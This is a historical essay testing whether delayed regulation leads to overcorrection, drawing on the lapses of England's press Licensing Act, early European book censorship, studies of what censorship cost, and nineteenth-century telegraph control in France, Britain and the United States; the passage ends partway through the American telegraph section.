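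Even so, most publishers ignored the licensers. The bibliographer D. F. McKenzie examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found a licence on only 52. Kazan concludes that the government never meant to license everything. It used the missing licence as a convenient charge against works it disliked for other reasons, so officials had more discretion than the Act gave them.

The Act also had a sunset clause that limited it to two years. Parliament extended it in 1664 and again in 1665, the second time until the end of the next parliament's first session. Charles kept the same parliament until 1679, so the Act ran for seventeen years, the last fourteen without another vote.

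### The lapse of 1679

The new parliament of 1679 met during a panic over an imaginary Catholic plot to murder the king. The Whigs, a party then taking shape, wanted to exclude his Catholic brother James from the throne. The Lord Chancellor asked for a better way to regulate the press, but nobody brought in a bill to renew the Act, and it expired on 10 June. Kazan thinks the Whigs let it expire because they needed the press to win public support. The same parliament passed the Habeas Corpus Act, which made it harder for the government to jail printers without trial.

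By March 1681 there were 23 periodicals, many of them fiercely anti-Catholic. Charles dismissed parliament that year and used proclamations and prosecutions against the opposition press, while L'Estrange answered the opposition papers in a loyalist one, the *Observator*. By August 1684 only four periodicals remained: L'Estrange's paper, the official *London Gazette*, a scientific journal and a list of London's deaths.

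James became king in 1685 and easily got parliament to revive the 1662 Act for seven years. The Whigs had held a majority in the Commons four years earlier, but they now had only 57 members because Charles had rewritten the charters of many towns to control who chose their MPs.

Licensing returned once the Crown had the votes in Parliament, after Charles had already silenced the opposition papers. If public anger at the press had brought it back, it should have returned around 1681, when those papers were at their height. James may have wanted licensing because he remembered them, and he also faced two rebellions in his first summer. But those memories were not enough to get a bill through a hostile parliament.

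### The refusal of 1695

James used the Act against Protestant writers. In 1686, for instance, the Stationers seized a book on the differences between the English and Roman Churches, while the king's printer was publishing Catholic works. William III and Mary II, who replaced James in the Revolution of 1688, kept the Act, but licensers now risked offending either of two organised parties. James Fraser, a Whig, lost the job after licensing a book that outraged the Tories. Parliament had his Tory successor, Edmund Bohun, dismissed after less than five months for licensing a pamphlet in which Charles Blount wrote that William ruled by right of conquest. Blount opposed licensing and had adapted *Areopagitica*.

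The Act came up for renewal in 1693, during this scandal. Its supporters put it in a bill with other expiring laws, and the Commons approved the bill by only 99 votes to 80. Independent printers and booksellers petitioned against it, arguing that the limits on presses had driven work to Holland and that a free trade would employ more than twice as many printers. Eleven lords protested too, partly because the Act let messengers search peers' houses. The renewal lasted a little over two years.

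The philosopher John Locke wrote a critique of the Act around December 1694 for friends in Parliament, chiefly the MP Edward Clarke. Locke thought people should be free to print whatever they could lawfully say, and should answer for both in the same courts. More than half of the critique concerned the Stationers, whose monopoly on ancient authors left scholars with bad, expensive editions. In a 1978 study of the Act's renewal and lapse, which both Robertson and Kazan draw on, Raymond Astbury gives Locke much of the credit for the outcome. Robertson reports that Astbury traced Locke's arguments to Blount's pamphlet and the petition of 1693, and indirectly to Milton.

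In February 1695 the Commons declined to renew the Act and asked for a new bill. Clarke's version had no compulsory licensing. The Lords responded in April by voting to restore the old Act, and on 17 April the House of Commons gave eighteen reasons for refusing. Several were practical. A customs officer could not open a packet of books unless a Stationer and a learned man chosen by the bishops were present, but could not know that it held books until he opened it. The Act set no limit on what a licenser could charge. It banned "offensive" books without defining them, so if James had still been king, books against Catholicism would have been offensive. (The Journal prints a stray "not" here, which reverses the sense.)

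The Commons' first, broader reason was that the Act had failed to stop sedition, which the courts could punish without it, while imposing heavy penalties in matters that concerned neither Church nor State. By this account, the law met two of the tests of overcorrection, because it reached well beyond the harm and a lighter tool was available. The Commons were arguing a case, so their account isn't neutral, but they had seen the Act at work for almost thirty years.

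Historians disagree about whether principle played much part in the 1695 lapse. The Victorian historian Thomas Macaulay wrote that the Commons said nothing about whether unlicensed printing was inherently good or bad, and Deazley agrees that their objections were mainly commercial. Robertson sees Locke's influence in the complaints about vague terms and searches, and quotes a 1695 letter in which Clarke and a colleague remarked that "property" was a popular word and "Licenser" was not.

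The sunset clause made a large difference. On 8 April the Lords wanted to renew the Act, but they gave way on 18 April and it expired on 3 May. Had it been permanent, the Commons would have needed the Lords' consent to repeal it. Because it was temporary, a disagreement between the two Houses was enough to end it, and anyone who wanted to restore licensing would need the consent of both.

### After 1695

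The press grew quickly. The *Gazette* was the only newspaper at the start of 1695, but three rivals were in wide circulation by the end of the year. According to Kazan, London had 50 presses in 1695 and 150 in 1705, and printers set up in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, where the Act had forbidden them. By 1704 newspapers were selling 44,000 copies a week.

Robertson counted the titles in a catalogue of surviving English printing. They averaged 1,749 a year from 1691 to 1694, rose sharply after the 1695 lapse and reached 3,001 in 1715. The lapse did not cause all of this growth. A law of 1694 required an election at least every three years, and elections and war gave people more to argue about. The spread of printing to new towns is easier to attribute to the lapse, since printing there had been illegal before.

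Complaints also came quickly. A secretary of state wrote in the summer of 1695 that London "swarmes with seditious Pamphletts". Queen Anne blamed the end of the Act for offensive books in 1702, and the clergy asked for new restraints in 1705 and 1711. Works that denied the Trinity or treated Christianity as a matter of reason especially alarmed the clergy.

Parliament considered nine press bills between 1695 and 1710, and the Commons passed none of them. Only one would have revived the 1662 Act, and it was still in committee when the session ended in March 1696. Later bills were less restrictive. Thomas Tenison, the Archbishop of Canterbury, left licensing out of his proposals, but they failed too. He complained in 1704 that members had rejected them simply because they were "bills of restraint".

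The government relied on other tools instead:

- **Prosecution.** Ministers turned more often to the law of seditious libel, and Chief Justice John Holt widened its reach. But the Crown's lawyers advised in May 1695 that officials could no longer search for presses on a general warrant, and needed sworn information about a particular case. Treason law remained available for the worst offences. In 1720 the state executed John Matthews, a nineteen-year-old apprentice, for printing a pamphlet in support of James II's exiled son.
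- **Propaganda.** Robert Harley, a leading minister under Queen Anne, generally preferred to influence the press rather than suppress it, and used the writer Daniel Defoe to put the government's case.
- **Copyright.** The Stationers lobbied to recover their lost protection, which led to the Statute of Anne in 1710. It gave authors, or the publishers who bought their rights, the sole right to print a new book for fourteen years, renewable once. It did not require anyone to approve the contents.
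- **Tax.** In 1712 yet another printing bill failed, but Parliament put a stamp tax on newspapers and short pamphlets. Some papers closed, until publishers found a loophole that Parliament did not shut until 1725.

The new arrangement could be brutal, as it was for Matthews, but it was less restrictive overall than licensing. Anyone could open a press, and most works needed no official's consent. Even in 1718, after the stamp tax and a campaign of prosecutions against Tory papers, there were 2,112 titles, about a fifth more than the yearly average just before the lapse.

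### Why licensing did not return a third time

| Lapse | Licensing returned after | Danger to the government | Stationers' Company | Other means of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1641 | 23 months | Civil war | Petitioned for licensing and helped to enforce it | Weak orders from Parliament |
| 1679 | 6 years | Fight over the succession, then two rebellions | Under closer royal control from 1684 | Trials, proclamations and a loyal paper |
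| 1695 | Never | War with France, rebellion in 1715 | Widely resented as a monopoly | Libel and treason law, propaganda, then a stamp tax |

The longest permissive period ended with a tax, and the shortest with full licensing. The delay view predicts the reverse, although part of this pattern is automatic, because a period is short whenever licensing returns quickly. A fairer test is whether pressure for licensing grew over time. After 1695 the clergy kept complaining, but the only bill to bring back the old Act came in the first year. This fits the argument that alarm fades with familiarity better than it fits the delay view.

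Danger to the government does not explain the difference either. Bohun had argued in 1693 that licensing should be renewed because England faced invasion and insurrection, and both dangers remained in 1695. Some historians think the government did not need licensing after 1695 because it managed opinion so well. But Charles II had managed the press even more thoroughly by 1684, and his brother James II still revived licensing.

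The Stationers' unpopularity mattered. In 1663 a group of printers asked for a monopoly of their own, but by 1693 independent printers were asking for free trade. Kazan links the change to the Revolution, after which Parliament and the courts grew hostile to monopolies granted by the Crown. This hostility explains why Parliament would not restore the guild's privileges, but Parliament could have kept the licensers without restoring those privileges.

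Kazan also argues that the new system of public borrowing needed an open press, because ordinary investors had to trust the government. This explanation is less convincing for the 1695 lapse. The Bank of England raised its first capital in 1694, while the Act was still in force, and investors got information about the loans from licensed papers.

Divided power is the best explanation for why licensing returned after the first two lapses but not the third. In 1643 the two Houses could choose their own licensers, and in 1685 the king had a parliament full of allies. In the 1690s the Lords and Commons disagreed, the parties alternated in office, and each had seen the other's licenser pass books it hated. Defoe warned in 1704 that licensing would serve whichever party was in power. Scotland had the same king, but its Privy Council could license books without a vote in parliament, and the council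 issued a new licensing measure in 1697.

But divided power cannot explain why the Whigs did not bring licensing back after 1715. They then had a rebellion to fear, and they had secured their majority by extending the life of parliament to seven years. By then thousands of people bought newspapers and printers had businesses to defend. Even John Oldmixon, a Whig pamphleteer who wanted harsher punishment for seditious writing, insisted in 1714 that his plan would not infringe "the Liberty of the Press". Twenty years without licensing had probably made it harder to restore, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest.

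Three lapses are not enough to determine which of these causes mattered most, because the third differed from the others in several ways. The lapses were also not independent, since Parliament copied earlier rules when it restored licensing, and many members who voted in 1695 remembered both the unlicensed press of 1679 and James's use of the Act. The English record shows that a long permissive period need not end in licensing, even in a country that is used to licensing and in danger, but not whether delay makes licensing somewhat more likely in general.

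## Whether early press control in Europe was lighter

Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, got its first printing press in about 1472 and began to require a licence for every book in 1502. It waited about 30 years, while England waited 62. Castile's government made unlicensed printing punishable by death in 1558, although its rules should have ended up lighter than England's if longer delays lead to heavier rules.

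Comparing Castile with the other early centres of printing shows whether it was an exception. In this table, a general control is one that covered books on every subject, and the wait is the time from the first press to the first such control.

| Place | First press | First partial control | First general control | Wait | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainz and the Holy Roman Empire | About 1450 | 1485, translations into German | 1529, licensing ordered by the imperial diet | 79 years | Strict laws, unevenly enforced by many princes and cities |
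| Papacy | 1465 | 1487, mainly in German dioceses | 1515, licensing | 50 years | Index of forbidden books from 1559 |
| Castile | About 1472 | None | 1502, licensing | 30 years | Death penalty from 1558 |
| Venice | 1469 | 1469, one printer's monopoly | 1527, licensing | 58 years | Roman Index enforced from 1559, weaker control after 1600 |
| France | 1470 | 1521, religious books | 1535, ban on all printing | 65 years | Ban dropped within weeks, strict edict in 1551 |
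| Dutch Republic | 1473 | 1521, Habsburg bans on Luther | Inherited from Habsburg rule | Not comparable | Bans on particular books, mostly after publication |

Among the lasting laws in the table, the harshest followed the shortest wait, and the longest wait led to a system that was weak in much of the Empire. The delay view predicts the opposite, although France's short-lived ban on all printing did come after a long wait. If the wait is measured from the first press to the first content control of any kind, the order changes, with the papacy first at 22 years and Venice last at 58, but the places that acted early still did not end up with lighter rules. These are only a few cases, and some of the dates are debatable.

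### Early rules in Germany, Rome and Castile

The bishops of Würzburg, in 1482, and Mainz, in 1485, were the first known to require approval of books before printing in their districts, according to de Bujanda (1971), in *Literary Censorship in Sixteenth-Century Spain*. The Mainz edict was limited. Archbishop Berthold of Henneberg worried that ordinary people would misread scripture in German. Under the edict, as translated in Kawohl's *Commentary on Privilege of the Prince-Bishop of Würzburg*, a printer could publish a Latin Bible without permission, but scholars at Mainz or Erfurt had to examine a German one first. A printer who went ahead without them risked excommunication, a fine and the loss of the books. Berthold also asked the city council of Frankfurt to have "one or two doctors" check the books on sale at its fair.

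This is close to the modest early rule that people worried about delay recommend, but it did not keep later rules modest. Emperor Charles V banned Luther's works in 1521, and in 1529 the imperial diet told local authorities to have all new works examined before printing. Those authorities often did not want to obey, especially once princes and cities began turning Protestant. Erfurt, where Berthold had stationed some of his examiners, remained Catholic, yet its printers had published 52 editions of Luther's books by 1556.

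The popes also began with narrow measures. Innocent VIII issued a bull on printing in 1487, but it seems to have had little influence outside Cologne and a few other German dioceses. Alexander VI required licences in four German church provinces in 1501, and Leo X extended the requirement to the whole Church in 1515. The Index of 1559 went much further. It condemned about 1,000 writings, more than half of which contained nothing against religion and were banned because their authors had left the Catholic faith. That meets the first test of overcorrection, since the ban reached well beyond the harm. Papal control also lasted a long time. According to Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books*, the Church's 1917 legal code still required clergy to get permission before they published anything.

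In Castile, Ferdinand and Isabella first encouraged the book trade with tax exemptions. Their decree of 1502 then required a licence to print or import any book. Officials burned unlicensed books in the town square, and the offender paid a fine and lost the right to work in the trade. Judges and bishops issued the licences, but *Commentary on the Catholic Monarchs' Licensing Rules (1502)* (Bellido, Xalabarder and Casas Valles, 2011) notes that the examiners mainly checked the quality and accuracy of the text. The Inquisition was not involved. The decree was not a response to the Reformation, since Luther was still an 18-year-old student.

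Castile's much harsher law of 1558 was a response to the discovery of a network that was importing Protestant books, mostly from Geneva. The Inquisition in Seville uncovered the network in October 1557, when it arrested Julián Hernández. The Inquisitor-General asked for the power to license books himself, but the government left licensing with the Royal Council and adopted several of his other proposals. Anyone who printed without a licence, or imported a book in Spanish from outside Castile, even from neighbouring Aragon, could now be executed and lose all their property. Censors had to sign every page of a manuscript, and inspectors visited bookshops and private libraries once a year. The law stayed in force for centuries.

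So a focusing event led to a very heavy law within a year, as the delay view would predict, but Castile had already been licensing books for 56 years. A defender of that view could reply that the old rules were lax, and the Royal Council did complain in 1554 that officials had granted licences on weak grounds. But stricter licensing at home would not have made much difference, because the books that caused the alarm came from abroad and Spanish printers hardly ever published the leading Protestant authors.

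### Venice and France

Venice's first control on printing was a monopoly granted in 1469, which gave the German printer Johannes of Speyer the sole right to print in the Republic's territory for five years. Kostylo's *Commentary on Johannes of Speyer's monopoly 1469* (2008) describes it as the earliest printing privilege on record. Johannes died the next year, which ended the monopoly. Dozens of printers moved in, and Venice came to produce about three quarters of the books published in Italy.

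In 1527 Venice's Council of Ten, which handled state security, began to require a licence for every book. But *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano, 2021) describes censorship in Venice as minimal until the 1540s. Since years when rules were not applied count as permissive, it may be fairer to say that Venice waited 78 years, until 1547.

Venice changed its policy that year because of events abroad. It had been friendly with England and the Protestant princes of Germany, and had been able to ignore the popes' complaints about heretical books. Then Henry VIII died, Charles V defeated the princes, and Venice needed Catholic allies against the Ottomans. It set up a tribunal for heresy with three clergymen and three nobles. Publishers still blocked an index of forbidden books in 1549, and the government withdrew another in 1554. Venice finally gave in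 to papal pressure and enforced the Index of 1559.

Venice imposed heavy control after a long wait, which can be counted as support for the delay view, but it acted when its foreign policy required it to. The popes had been complaining since 1520, and Venice might have gone on ignoring them if it had kept its Protestant allies.

France produced the most extreme rule in the table. In October 1534 posters attacking the Catholic Mass appeared overnight in Paris and other towns. The following January, Francis I banned all printing, on pain of hanging. The Parlement of Paris, the kingdom's chief law court, objected, and he suspended the ban about six weeks later. The ban was an overcorrection by almost any standard, and it came 65 years after the first French press. But Francis had required theologians to approve religious books since 1521, so here too a panic led to a drastic rule in a country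 that already had licensing. A more lasting royal edict, in 1551, banned all books from Geneva, tightened the theologians' control and ordered regular inspections of bookshops.

### The Low Countries before and after the revolt

The Low Countries offer a better comparison, because the north and the south had the same ruler and much the same printing history until the 1570s. Charles V began banning books there in 1521, and in 1550 he made printing, selling or owning heretical books a capital crime. Philip II added an ordinance on printers in 1570, which Buning (2022) discusses in *Commentary on the Ordinance concerning Printers*. Then the northern provinces rebelled and formed the Dutch Republic.

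The south stayed Catholic under Habsburg rule and adopted the Roman Index of 1564 by royal edict. In the north, provinces and towns shared authority over the press and rarely examined books before printing. They banned some books, usually after publication. The Court of Holland, for instance, banned Spinoza's *Theological-Political Treatise* in 1674, four years after it appeared. Printers who got into trouble in one town could often move to another, and a ban in a neighbouring country brought northern printers business.

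Both halves got their first rules after the same delay, so the delay can't explain why they ended up so different. The revolt changed both the rulers' religion and the structure of government, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed to the difference.

### The Ottoman dispute

The Ottoman Empire no longer looks like the clearest case of early and very heavy control. In the usual story, two sultans banned printing in the decades after Gutenberg, and the ban lasted until the 1720s. In an essay quoted by Marginal Revolution, the historian Kathryn Schwartz traces this story to early modern Europeans trying to explain why Ottomans did not print. Ottoman writers adopted it in the nineteenth century, and twentieth-century historians made it the standard account.

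Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reproduces an early European report that the Ottomans could not be "induced as yet to use printing" because they thought their scriptures would no longer be scriptures if printed. That describes reluctance rather than a ban. Pearse also mentions that the historian John-Paul Ghobrial suggests another supposed ban applied only to non-Muslims printing in the language of the Muslim rulers. This would fit with Jewish printers working in Istanbul from the 1490s.

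Ayalon reports in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's 1727 decree approving a Turkish press listed as many as ten benefits of printing. But printing in Turkish and Arabic did not expand much until the nineteenth century, so the lack of official permission was evidently not the only obstacle. Schwartz argues in *Book history, print, and the Middle East* that scholars have treated the European experience as the norm and the Ottoman one as a departure that needs explaining.

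If Schwartz is right, the Ottoman Empire is not evidence that early control was heavy. It also does not show the effect of a long permissive period, since few people printed in Turkish or Arabic during those centuries.

### What censorship cost

In *Freedom of the Press?*, the economists Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021) measured how Catholic censorship affected printers and authors. They matched the 2,118 authors whom Catholic authorities had put on an index by 1600 with a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. For each index, they compared how often printers in nearby cities published listed and unlisted authors before and after it came out. For example, if a listed author's chance of being printed fell by 2 percentage points and an unlisted author's by half a point, the estimated effect of the index would be a fall of 1.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences,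 removes any general decline in printing that affected listed and unlisted authors alike.

Before the Paris index of 1544, an author it would later list had a 2.3 percent chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two thirds. The Louvain index of 1546 cut the chance by half. Indexes generally worked best within the territory of the government behind them. The Munich index of 1582, for example, lowered the chance by 1.2 points in Bavaria but only 0.2 points elsewhere.

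In Spain the first index made almost no difference, because Spanish printers were already publishing hardly any of the listed authors. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the Inquisition, which had been active since 1478. Early control may therefore have been effective in Spain, but it was not light, and it did not prevent the law of 1558.

Comino and colleagues studied 27 family publishing firms in Venice between 1537 and 1587. They classed 18 of them as exposed to censorship, because more of the books these firms had published before 1547 later appeared on an index. After 1559 the exposed firms brought out 6.7 fewer new editions a year than if they had kept pace with the other nine, a fall of 51 percent. But some of their business had gone to those rivals. Using German and Swiss publishers for comparison instead, the researchers found that about half of the gap came from losses at the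 exposed firms and half from gains at the other nine.

The exposed firms also became less willing to publish living authors, even those not on any index. Across the city, the sharpest decline was in literature, especially in Italian, although the Church had originally targeted heresy. The Index therefore discouraged books it had not banned. However, the sample is small, and the researchers found no significant effect when they used each firm's exact share of forbidden books instead of dividing the firms into two groups.

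The two studies are hard to reconcile on the effect of the 1549 index, which Venice never enforced. Becker and colleagues find that printers near Venice published fewer listed authors in the decade after it, while Comino and colleagues find no extra decline at the exposed Venetian firms until 1559. Becker and colleagues included cities up to 500 kilometres away, so the earlier drop may have happened outside Venice. Printers may also have become cautious once they knew which authors the authorities disliked.

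Blasutto and de la Croix (2023), in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, study censorship's effect on scholarship over a longer period. They collected data on nearly 3,000 published scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, and counted the editions of their works in modern library catalogues. The median Italian scholar active between 1470 and 1539 had 93 publications, compared with 53 for Europe as a whole. By 1680-1749, the Italian median had fallen to 27, while the European median was 51.

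Many things besides censorship could have caused this decline, so they built a model to separate the effects. Each generation of authors learns from the books left by the last, and printers choose between conformist and revolutionary works. Censorship removes some revolutionary books, which leaves the next generation with fewer such ideas to build on and makes conformist work more attractive. In the model, a censorship rate of 18 percent is enough to reduce the share of nonconformist authors from 52 to 29 percent over about two centuries. Without censorship, they estimate, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 percent higher, which is different from 43 percent more publications because a logarithm grows more slowly than the number itself. Italy's falling income had about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

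The 43 percent estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Index. But together the three studies give good reason to think that heavy control was harmful and that its effects spread well beyond heresy.

None of these studies tests whether delay made press control heavy. Becker and colleagues compare listed authors with unlisted ones, and Comino and colleagues compare exposed firms with other firms. Neither compares governments that acted early with those that acted late. Blasutto and de la Croix include the Church's decision to start censoring, but they chose the cost of setting up censorship so that censorship in the model would begin at about the right date. We therefore can't learn from the model why the Church acted when it did, or whether it would have been gentler had it acted sooner.

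The Venetian study bears on the question indirectly. Its method assumes that the 1547 policy change surprised printers and was unrelated to how each firm had behaved. If that assumption is sound, diplomacy explains the timing of the crackdown better than a build-up of harm from the Venetian press does.

### Religion, divided authority and timing

Early action did not lead to lighter press control in these cases. Castile and the papacy were among the first to act, and both ended up with severe, long-lasting control. Mainz began with a narrow rule, but the Empire's later leniency resulted far more from its political divisions than from Berthold's edict.

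Governments that are keen on control may both start sooner and go further, so this pattern doesn't mean that acting early makes rules heavier. Ferdinand and Isabella had set up the Inquisition 24 years before they licensed books, so they were not a typical government that happened to regulate early.

Religious conflict explains the timing of the harshest rules much better than the length of the delay does. France, Castile and Venice first regulated the press after different delays, yet all three tightened control in the 1550s, as Protestantism spread and Catholic governments hardened against it. Catholicism alone was not the cause, because Venice was just as Catholic in 1530, when it regulated its printers only lightly. Religious conflict also does not explain every rule, since the Mainz edict and Castile's first licensing law predate the Reformation.

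Divided authority helps explain how much the rules restricted printers in practice. In the Empire and the Dutch Republic, a printer could find a friendlier ruler or town nearby. Even in France, the Paris indexes drove some of the trade to Lyon and other provincial cities, where the Paris theologians had little power. In Castile, the Royal Council had no rival authority within the kingdom. But divided authority did not always bring lighter control. The Habsburg Netherlands were divided under Charles V and still harsh, and Venice was lenient before 1547 despite being centralised.

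Defenders of the delay view have one good reply. All these places may have waited too long to regulate printing, and the differences between them may be too small to show the effect. Nearly all of them got their first press between 1450 and 1476, so they had been printing for decades by the time of the Reformation. Even Castile's 30-year delay may have been too long to count as early regulation.

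A larger dataset could test this. Hundreds of European towns had a press by 1600, and some got theirs only a few years before the Reformation reached them. For each town, historians would need to record when printing began, what rules applied, how severe they were on each of the five features, and how often officials enforced them. They would also need to record the strength of the Protestant movement, the number of competing authorities and the influence of any printers' guild. Towns that never made any rules would have to be included. If delay matters, a town that had been printing for 50 years when Luther's books arrived should have ended up with heavier rules than a similar town that had been printing for ten.

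The catalogue that Becker and colleagues used already covers much of the data on printing, but nobody seems to have coded the laws in this way. Even with that coding, any difference between towns that regulated early and late could partly reflect other causes. Printing spread outwards from Mainz, so the towns with the oldest presses also tended to be large trading centres close to where the Reformation began, and their rulers had more reason to worry about books regardless of how long they had waited to regulate them.

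## Telegraph control in France, Britain and the United States

France, Britain and the United States all adopted the electric telegraph in the 1840s, but their governments took control of it at different times. The French state had run an optical telegraph since 1794 and also kept the electric one for itself. Britain left telegraphs to private companies for more than twenty years, then bought the companies out. The United States leased out its only government line in 1847, and Congress did not put telegraph rates under federal regulation until 1910.

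The three governments also controlled different things. Under state ownership, the government runs the wires and usually bans rivals. Under rate regulation, private companies run the wires, but an official body can overrule their prices. Under content licensing, officials decide whether a particular message may be sent. State ownership doesn't have to involve content licensing, and officials can also screen telegrams on private wires. Content licensing most resembles the press controls of earlier centuries, but a state monopoly also heavily restricts anyone who wants to run a line.

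### The fraud on the Bordeaux line

*French Optical Telegraphy, 1793-1855* (Field, 1994) explains how the French system worked before electricity. Towers stood 8 to 10 kilometres apart, each with three movable arms on its roof. An operator watched the tower on one side through a telescope and copied the position of its arms for the tower on the other side. Two signals together gave a page and a line in a secret codebook of 8,464 entries, so the operators did not know what they were sending. By the 1840s the network had more than 530 stations.

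Claude Chappe, the inventor of the French optical telegraph, wanted to sell the service to merchants and bankers. The French government refused, but agreed to telegraph the results of the national lottery because speculators in the provinces had been taking bets after the draw.

Market news from Paris normally took about four days to reach Bordeaux, according to *The First Telecom Scam* (2025). In the 1830s two Bordeaux bankers, the Blanc brothers, bribed a telegraph operator at Tours to get it sooner. When prices in Paris moved, a confederate sent a package by fast coach to the Tours telegraph office, where the operator put a deliberate mistake into a government message. Operators further south copied the mistake, and the brothers learned from it which way the market had gone. They used Tours because it lay just beyond a station where officials logged and checked the messages from Paris.

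The authorities eventually caught the brothers and put them on trial. They escaped punishment because they had not broken any existing law, according to Parisian Fields' *The Rise and Fall of the Visual Telegraph* (2017).

### The French law of 1837

In May 1837 France made it a crime to transmit signals without authorisation, whether by telegraph machine or "by any other means". Offenders faced a month to a year in prison and a fine of 1,000 to 10,000 francs, and the court had to order their equipment destroyed.

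The Musée de La Poste, the French postal museum, presents this law as the result of the fraud, which it dates to 1834-36. If so, the fraud was a focusing event of the kind the delay view describes. But the government was already debating private telegraphs in 1833, because some people had concluded after the revolution of 1830 that they were free to build their own. Alexander Ferrier ran one from Paris to Rouen to carry stock prices. According to Field, his line closed in 1834 in the aftermath of the Bordeaux scandal, which is hard to reconcile with the museum's dates. The fraud probably made the law easier to pass, but the government had other reasons to want it.

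The law overcorrected for the fraud. The Blancs had used the state's towers and corrupted its employees, so banning private lines would not have stopped them. A narrower law against bribing operators or tampering with messages would have addressed the problem. The harm was also modest, since the main victims were Bordeaux traders who had dealt with better-informed rivals.

The law makes more sense as protection for a government that had good reason to fear what rebels might do with their own telegraph. The regime had come to power through a revolution, and in 1834 it had set prison terms for anyone who destroyed a telegraph or seized a station by force. Private telegraphs were a realistic possibility for at most seven years before the ban, so a severe law followed a short permissive period. This counts against the view that delay leads to overcorrection.

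### Opening the French telegraph to the public

France relaxed its rules as the electric telegraph spread. In 1849 the interior minister, Jules Dufaure, told the Assembly that private use would be no more dangerous than the railways, provided the state kept the sole right to transmit and could suspend the service. The Assembly passed a law on those lines in November 1850, and the public could send telegrams from March 1851.

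Customers had to prove who they were, sign the message and write it in plain language, which ruled out private codes. The director of the telegraph office could refuse any message he thought contrary to public order or good morals. A sender in Paris could appeal to the interior minister, and one elsewhere could appeal to the prefect or another official. Even after transmission, the receiving office could ask the authorities to delay or forbid delivery.

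A message of up to twenty words cost 3 francs plus 12 centimes for every 10 kilometres, so sending one 500 kilometres cost 9 francs. The French state owned the wires, set the prices and licensed the content. This control was heavy, but lighter than the total ban on public use that it replaced.

### Private telegraphs in Britain

The British government controlled the telegraph much less tightly. Ordinary messages needed no approval, and during unrest in Ireland the government even let a private company transmit the orders sending regiments there. In a grave emergency, a secretary of state could take over the telegraphs for a week at a time, with compensation for the owners.

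Several telegraph companies competed, though they alternated between cutting prices and cooperating. One of them, the United Kingdom Electric Telegraph Company, began operating in 1860, planning to charge a uniform shilling per message, modelled on the penny post, according to BT Archives' *Private Telegraph Companies*. The number of public messages grew about a hundredfold, from just under 65,000 in 1850 to some 6.5 million by 1868.

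Customers still complained about high prices and about late or garbled messages. Coverage was also poor because the companies clustered their offices where they could make the most money. About 70 percent of the population had poor service or none, according to the New Statesman (2019). Reformers often cited the state telegraphs of Belgium and Switzerland as models. But the campaign for nationalisation itself caused some of the trouble. The companies stopped expanding and spent less on maintenance after the debate began in 1866, presumably because they expected the government to buy them.

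The Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce led the campaign, and other chambers of commerce and the newspapers joined it. In 1867 the economist William Stanley Jevons added a theoretical case, arguing that a government could run a business well if the work was routine, needed a single national system and little capital, and served customers who would notice mistakes at once. The post met those conditions, and he thought the telegraph came close enough. But he saw a weakness in the comparison, because a postman can carry a hundred letters almost as easily as one, whereas clerks have to send each telegram separately, so costs rise with traffic.

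### What nationalisation cost

The government based its plan on a report by Frank Scudamore, a senior Post Office official. In *The British State Telegraphs*, a hostile history, the American economist Meyer (1907) argues that Parliament never examined the report properly, because both parties had committed themselves to nationalisation before anyone had tested Scudamore's figures. Disraeli's government also wanted to show progress before the 1868 general election. To get its bill through, it gave the telegraph companies, railways and newspapers practically everything they asked for.

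The 1868 Act authorised the purchase, and another in 1869 created the state monopoly, as a journal of the ITU, the international telegraph union, noted in 1873. The Post Office took over in February 1870. Meyer, who gives the sums in dollars, compares the results with the forecasts:

| | Estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purchase | $15-20 million, later $30 million | About $40 million |
| Railways' rights in the lines | $3.5 million | $10-11 million |
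| Completing the network | $1 million, later $1.5 million | $8.5 million |
| Running costs as a share of revenue | 51-56 percent | Over 92.5 percent on average |

The railways' rights were expensive because most telegraph lines ran beside their tracks, and the first estimates left out their cost, according to History of Information's *The Electric Telegraph Company is Nationalized*. Meyer concedes that ministers had told Parliament they could afford $40-50 million, and that it is hard to say whether they paid too much for what they got.

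Customers benefited from the change. The New Statesman reports that within two years the number of telegrams had doubled and the average price had fallen by a third. Newspapers got a special rate that Scudamore thought unprofitable. By Meyer's account, the telegraphs were covering their costs by 1880, but the House of Commons then cut the charge almost in half against the government's wishes, and later raised wages under pressure from the staff. The deficits therefore resulted partly from a choice to subsidise telegrams, which mainly helped people who sent a lot of them, including those who bet on horses. Jevons lost his enthusiasm after looking at the accounts.

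British nationalisation fits the delay view better than the French law does. Complaints built up for years, and Parliament then hurriedly passed a law based on a plan that few members had examined. Parliament could have taken the milder step of capping telegraph prices, as it already did for railways. The monopoly also reached well beyond the original complaints. In 1880 a court held that a telephone counted as a telegraph, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 3*, and the monopoly later covered wireless. *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000), an article by the historian David Hochfelder, concludes that the state telegraph was cheap and accessible but held back the telephone industry. Other historians put more weight on how people in Britain chose to use telephones.

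But no disaster or scandal prompted the British law, and it was not meant to punish anyone. The companies' shareholders got a generous price. Belgium and Switzerland also had state telegraphs by the early 1850s, so a country did not need twenty years of private telegraphs to end up with public ownership.

### Western Union and the postal telegraph bills

The American government had the chance to own the telegraph from the start. A House committee, quoted in History of Computer Communications, urged the government to secure "the regulation of a system" that a private monopoly might otherwise control. In 1843, Congress gave the inventor Samuel Morse $30,000 to build a line from Washington to Baltimore.

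The Post Office took charge of the line in 1845. In 1846, Postmaster General Cave Johnson warned Congress against leaving such a powerful instrument in private hands without legal control, according to Broadband Breakfast. Congress did not fund extensions, and a private company leased the line the following year.

US telegraph companies competed fiercely at first. By 1851 there were 75 of them, and rates between New York and Buffalo fell by more than half as new firms arrived, according to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*. But a message from Boston to St Louis might cross the lines of five firms, none of which took responsibility if it went astray. Mergers reduced both this problem and competition. In 1866 Western Union absorbed its last two large rivals, leaving it with more than 90 percent of the market.

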